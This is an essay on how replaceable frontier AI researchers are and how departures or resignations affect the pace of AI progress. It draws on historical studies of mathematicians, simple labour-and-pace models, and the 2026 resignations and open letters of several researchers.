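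A frontier lab would probably recover from departures better than those departments did, because it can offer a replacement millions of dollars and isn't run by people who have just driven out some of the best candidates. It would probably cope worse with losing its equipment, because training a large model requires processors, while a mathematician in 1940 could work without a building.

The results for coauthors seem more relevant to AI than those for neighbours, because frontier researchers work in large teams. After the dismissals, the scientists who had emigrated almost stopped writing papers with those who had stayed. Similarly, a researcher who moves from DeepMind to OpenAI can no longer discuss her work with her old team. Her departure may affect DeepMind much as a death would, even though she still works on frontier AI.

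### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union had the opposite effect, because it suddenly added researchers to American mathematics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them, or around 300, settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Many of the new arrivals were outstanding.

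In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped with Soviet research to those whose subjects didn't. After Soviet émigrés arrived, the first group became less productive. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very important paper. The émigrés' papers made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

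This probably happened because universities had a limited number of good posts and the newcomers took some of them. If so, this is the most worrying of the four experiments for anyone who assumes that a net addition of researchers means faster progress. A lab could bring 300 people into frontier AI and get little extra research if they compete with existing staff for something scarce. The scarce resource was probably jobs in mathematics and could be computing power in AI. However, AI companies have been buying more processors as they hire, whereas universities in the 1990s had little money for extra professors.

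### From people to pace

All four experiments measured publications, but critics of the safety-motivated labs care about how soon powerful AI arrives. Inferring that timing from publications requires some assumptions.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a lab has 1,000 researchers and the best ten do 20 per cent of the research. If all ten leave and their replacements do half as much research, the lab's effective research labour falls by 10 per cent. Its pace should fall by less, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work and share the same computers. If pace varies with the square root of research labour, it falls by about 5 per cent, and a year's progress takes nearly three weeks longer.

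The assumption that replacements would be half as good as the people who left is more generous than it looks. Each of the best ten does 2 per cent of the research, while the other 990 average about 0.08 per cent. Someone half as good as one of the best ten would be about 12 times as productive as the average colleague. Such a person probably already has an important job at this lab or another, and her old work would suffer when she moved. If the replacements are only as good as the average colleague, research labour falls by 19 per cent and the pace of research by about 10 per cent.

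The square root is also only a guess. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that offer a check on it. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies were each asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its computing power grew at the usual rate.

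The five thought progress would be roughly two to 20 times faster. Only one expected it to be as much as 20 times faster, which would fit 60 years of progress into three. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two, and 30 years of progress to take ten. Most said the main obstacle would be the time it takes to run experiments. One said his field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers.

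If the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to some power, then 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast when the power is about 0.1, and 20 times as fast when it is about 0.44. Both powers are below 0.5, which is the square root. The table applies the square root and the power of 0.1 to several versions of the example.

| Share of research done by the best ten | Quality of replacements | Fall in research labour | Fall in pace, square root | Fall in pace, power of 0.1 |
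|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half as good | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 90% as good | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | Same as the average colleague | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | Half as good | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 5% | Half as good | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The last column is probably too low for a real departure. With 900 times the labour, a lab would have far more ideas than it could test, so computing power would limit almost everything. A lab that loses ten people today isn't in that position. Each extra researcher adds less as the number of researchers per processor rises, so a small cut from today's level should slow the lab more than a power of 0.1 implies. The interviews are also weak evidence, because Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts, thought them most representative of people who expect fast progress, and reported that they were very unsure of their numbers.

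The table describes one lab rather than the whole field. When Shazeer went from DeepMind to OpenAI, DeepMind may have slowed down, but OpenAI presumably sped up. The field loses a researcher's work only if the researcher stops doing it or is on garden leave.

### Ideas and computers

A lab can improve its models with larger training runs or better algorithms. A lab that lost its best researchers could keep up by buying more chips if all progress came from larger training runs, but it can't buy better algorithms in the same way.

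But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms too. One person Forethought interviewed listed many things a lab could still improve, including its network design and choice of training data, but said it would need computing power to test the changes. Computing power therefore limits how many ideas a lab can test, and its researchers decide which ones to test.

The effect of losing the best researchers therefore depends on how much better they are at choosing experiments. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about this. One thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest, so someone who could pick those few would be very hard to replace. Another said that many researchers are already excellent at choosing, and that random variation in the results limits how good anyone can get. If the second view is right,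 the best ten people in the example probably do less than 20 per cent of the research.

### When AI systems write the code

In late 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. By 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading labs. This has probably made it easier to replace people whose main skill is programming, because a lab can now give some of their work to its own models.

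AI could also make it easier for a successor to take over. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI systems doing research to write well-documented code and log every experiment, including why it was run and what it showed. Much of that information is now in people's heads, which is partly why companies pay so much for recruits who know which experiments failed. With a complete log, a successor could learn in weeks what might otherwise take a year.

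But handing programming to AI can also widen the gap between the best researchers and everyone else. Suppose a star researcher spends 60 per cent of her time programming, where she is no better than her replacement, and 40 per cent choosing and interpreting experiments, where she is twice as good. Overall, she gets 1.4 times as much done. If AI takes over all the programming and both of them spend their whole time on experiments, she gets twice as much done, so her replacement goes from being 71 per cent as productive as she is to 50 per cent.

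The shortage of computing power makes top researchers harder to replace. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company with limited processors shouldn't run a digital researcher unless its ideas are better than the best human's, because testing a worse idea uses processors that could have tested a better one. The same reasoning applies to a human replacement. If a lab can run only 20 large experiments this year and already has 20 excellent proposals, a merely good researcher adds almost nothing.

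AI-written code has therefore probably made most of a lab's staff easier to replace and a few harder. A lab might move from the first row of the table, where the best ten researchers do 20 per cent of the research, towards the fourth, where they do half. This would last only until AI systems could choose experiments better than people. After that, a lab might hardly slow down whoever left. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses whether research would then speed up more and more without extra hardware, and treats limited computing power as the best objection.

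### The resignations of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several people who worked on frontier AI, or had helped to create it, publicly argued about whether researchers should leave the labs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge amount of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a thread in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

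Those three words are an everyday version of the replaceability argument. Coxon responded by asking his colleagues to use their position to call for different conditions. He didn't try to refute the argument by claiming that Anthropic would be slower without him. He thought that agreements between American labs to limit their pace had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

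Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. About ten days later, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that his former colleagues feel they face a dilemma: if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, but if they continue, they may take part in something enormously harmful.

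A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, since people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He asked researchers to leave and suggested work like that of LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

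Many people who shared these fears stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what people there believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). So he and Coxon disagreed mainly about what an employee should do about the danger.

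### Are the arguments consistent?

If someone else would have done Coxon's work on pretraining, his three years in the job did little to speed up AI, and his resignation did little to slow it down. If nobody else could have done it, both changed the pace of AI. A researcher who excuses joining a lab by saying it would have found someone else can't also expect to slow the lab down by quitting.

A researcher's leaving might matter more to a lab than her joining did. If the lab had failed to recruit her in 2023, it would have lost a promising newcomer and could have hired the next candidate on its list. By 2026 she knows its methods and its failed experiments, and her successor has to learn them. The lab could lose some months of her work, but the difference shrinks as the successor catches up.

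People also combine two claims that conflict. A founder might say that her lab hired only researchers who would otherwise have worked at Google, while one of her employees might say that if he left the field, someone new to it would replace him. The founder's claim is true only if researchers are so scarce that a new lab has to hire them from other employers, but the employee's claim depends on many people outside the field being ready to join it.

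Under the net-addition formula, the share of a new lab's hires who are net additions is *e* / (*e* + *d*). When researchers leave frontier AI, the share whom the field never replaces is *d* / (*e* + *d*), so the two shares add to one. The table assumes a demand elasticity (*d*) of 1.

| Supply elasticity (*e*) | Net addition from a lab that hires 100 | Net loss if 100 researchers leave the field |
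|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 59 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 |

So someone who believes that OpenAI mostly reshuffled researchers should also believe that a researcher who gives up frontier AI leaves a lasting gap. Her lab may fill her post within weeks, but probably by hiring from another lab, which then has a post to fill, and eventually one stays empty. Someone can consistently claim that neither the labs nor their employees make much difference only by arguing that the number of researchers hardly affects the pace of progress. The lowest estimates from the Forethought interviews would support that argument.

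### Reasons to stay

The dilemma Benton describes is consistent if the successor is as skilled as the person who left but less cautious. In that case, leaving makes the lab more reckless without slowing it down. This is a good argument for staying if cautious employees change what their lab does, for example by delaying a release or finding a dangerous flaw that others would have missed. Some useful work is also hard to do from outside, such as studying the newest models before the public can use them.

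The argument's weak point is its assumption that cautious employees have that much influence. Benton himself, who had worked at a frontier company, wrote that competition pushes all such companies to spend too little on safety. Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had more or less resigned themselves to the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Employees who have given up on changing the company's course provide less of the benefit that is supposed to justify staying. They may also own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down, which gives them a reason to overestimate the good they are doing.

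Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the labs, has proposed a condition for this defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure what is right for someone who believes she can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. But he thinks anyone who builds superintelligence on those grounds takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Hubinger partly fulfilled that duty when he said publicly that his employer has no plan for the central problem.

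Another former Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led its research infrastructure team, published an open letter on 1 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, Zarkesh argued that Anthropic thinks it must stay ahead because it trusts nobody else to build AI safely, and that this has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. If he is right, Anthropic could have sped up AI even if all its researchers were replaceable, because its rivals work faster when they have another strong competitor.

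### Reasons to leave

Coxon's best reason for resigning was the signal it sent. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People sometimes suspect companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI to make their products sound powerful, but someone who has just given up his shares has no such motive. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that his post had more than 150 million views within about two days, and complained that he hadn't told people what to do about the danger. That is a little unfair, since his thread mentions pacing agreements and a temporary ban, though only in a couple of sentences.

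The post clearly influenced public discussion. Benton published his own account sooner because of it, Bengio built part of his letter around it, and Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei on television whether AI could kill all humans. Its effect on what labs did is less clear. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks, who also backed Coxon publicly, showed that employees can give much the same warning without resigning. But far fewer people might have noticed if Coxon hadn't resigned first.

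A signal like this also requires the researcher to have joined a lab. The public listened to Coxon because he had built the models he was warning about. That doesn't make joining a lab in order to resign a good plan, because the researcher speeds up AI in the meantime unless she is replaceable, and resignations after the first few may attract less attention.

Safety researchers have more reason to leave a lab if it can replace them. If Anthropic can fill Benton's old job with someone equally good, its safety work continues and METR gains a researcher. If it can't, Anthropic loses safety work, and what he does at METR has to make up for that. Someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable and wants AI to slow down, has more reason to leave if the lab can't replace him, because otherwise his departure won't slow it down.

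Bengio's argument for leaving rests mostly on what people could do elsewhere. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but that it lacked time and people. A good researcher may be much harder to replace at a small non-profit than at a lab that can outbid almost anyone. But Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, so he has as much reason to overrate its prospects as a lab's leaders have to overrate theirs.

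He was also writing to many people at once, and a group is harder to replace than any one of its members. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The employees wanted him to return, not slower progress, but the board evidently didn't think it could replace them.

Suppose frontier AI has 1,000 researchers and 100 ordinary ones leave together. With *e* at 0.7 and *d* at 1, the field shrinks by 59 people, and by the square-root rule its pace falls by about 3 per cent. If only the ten best researchers left and average researchers took over their work, the pace would fall by about 10 per cent. A call to leave would therefore slow AI much more if it persuaded a few of the people who choose the experiments than if it persuaded ten times as many of their colleagues.
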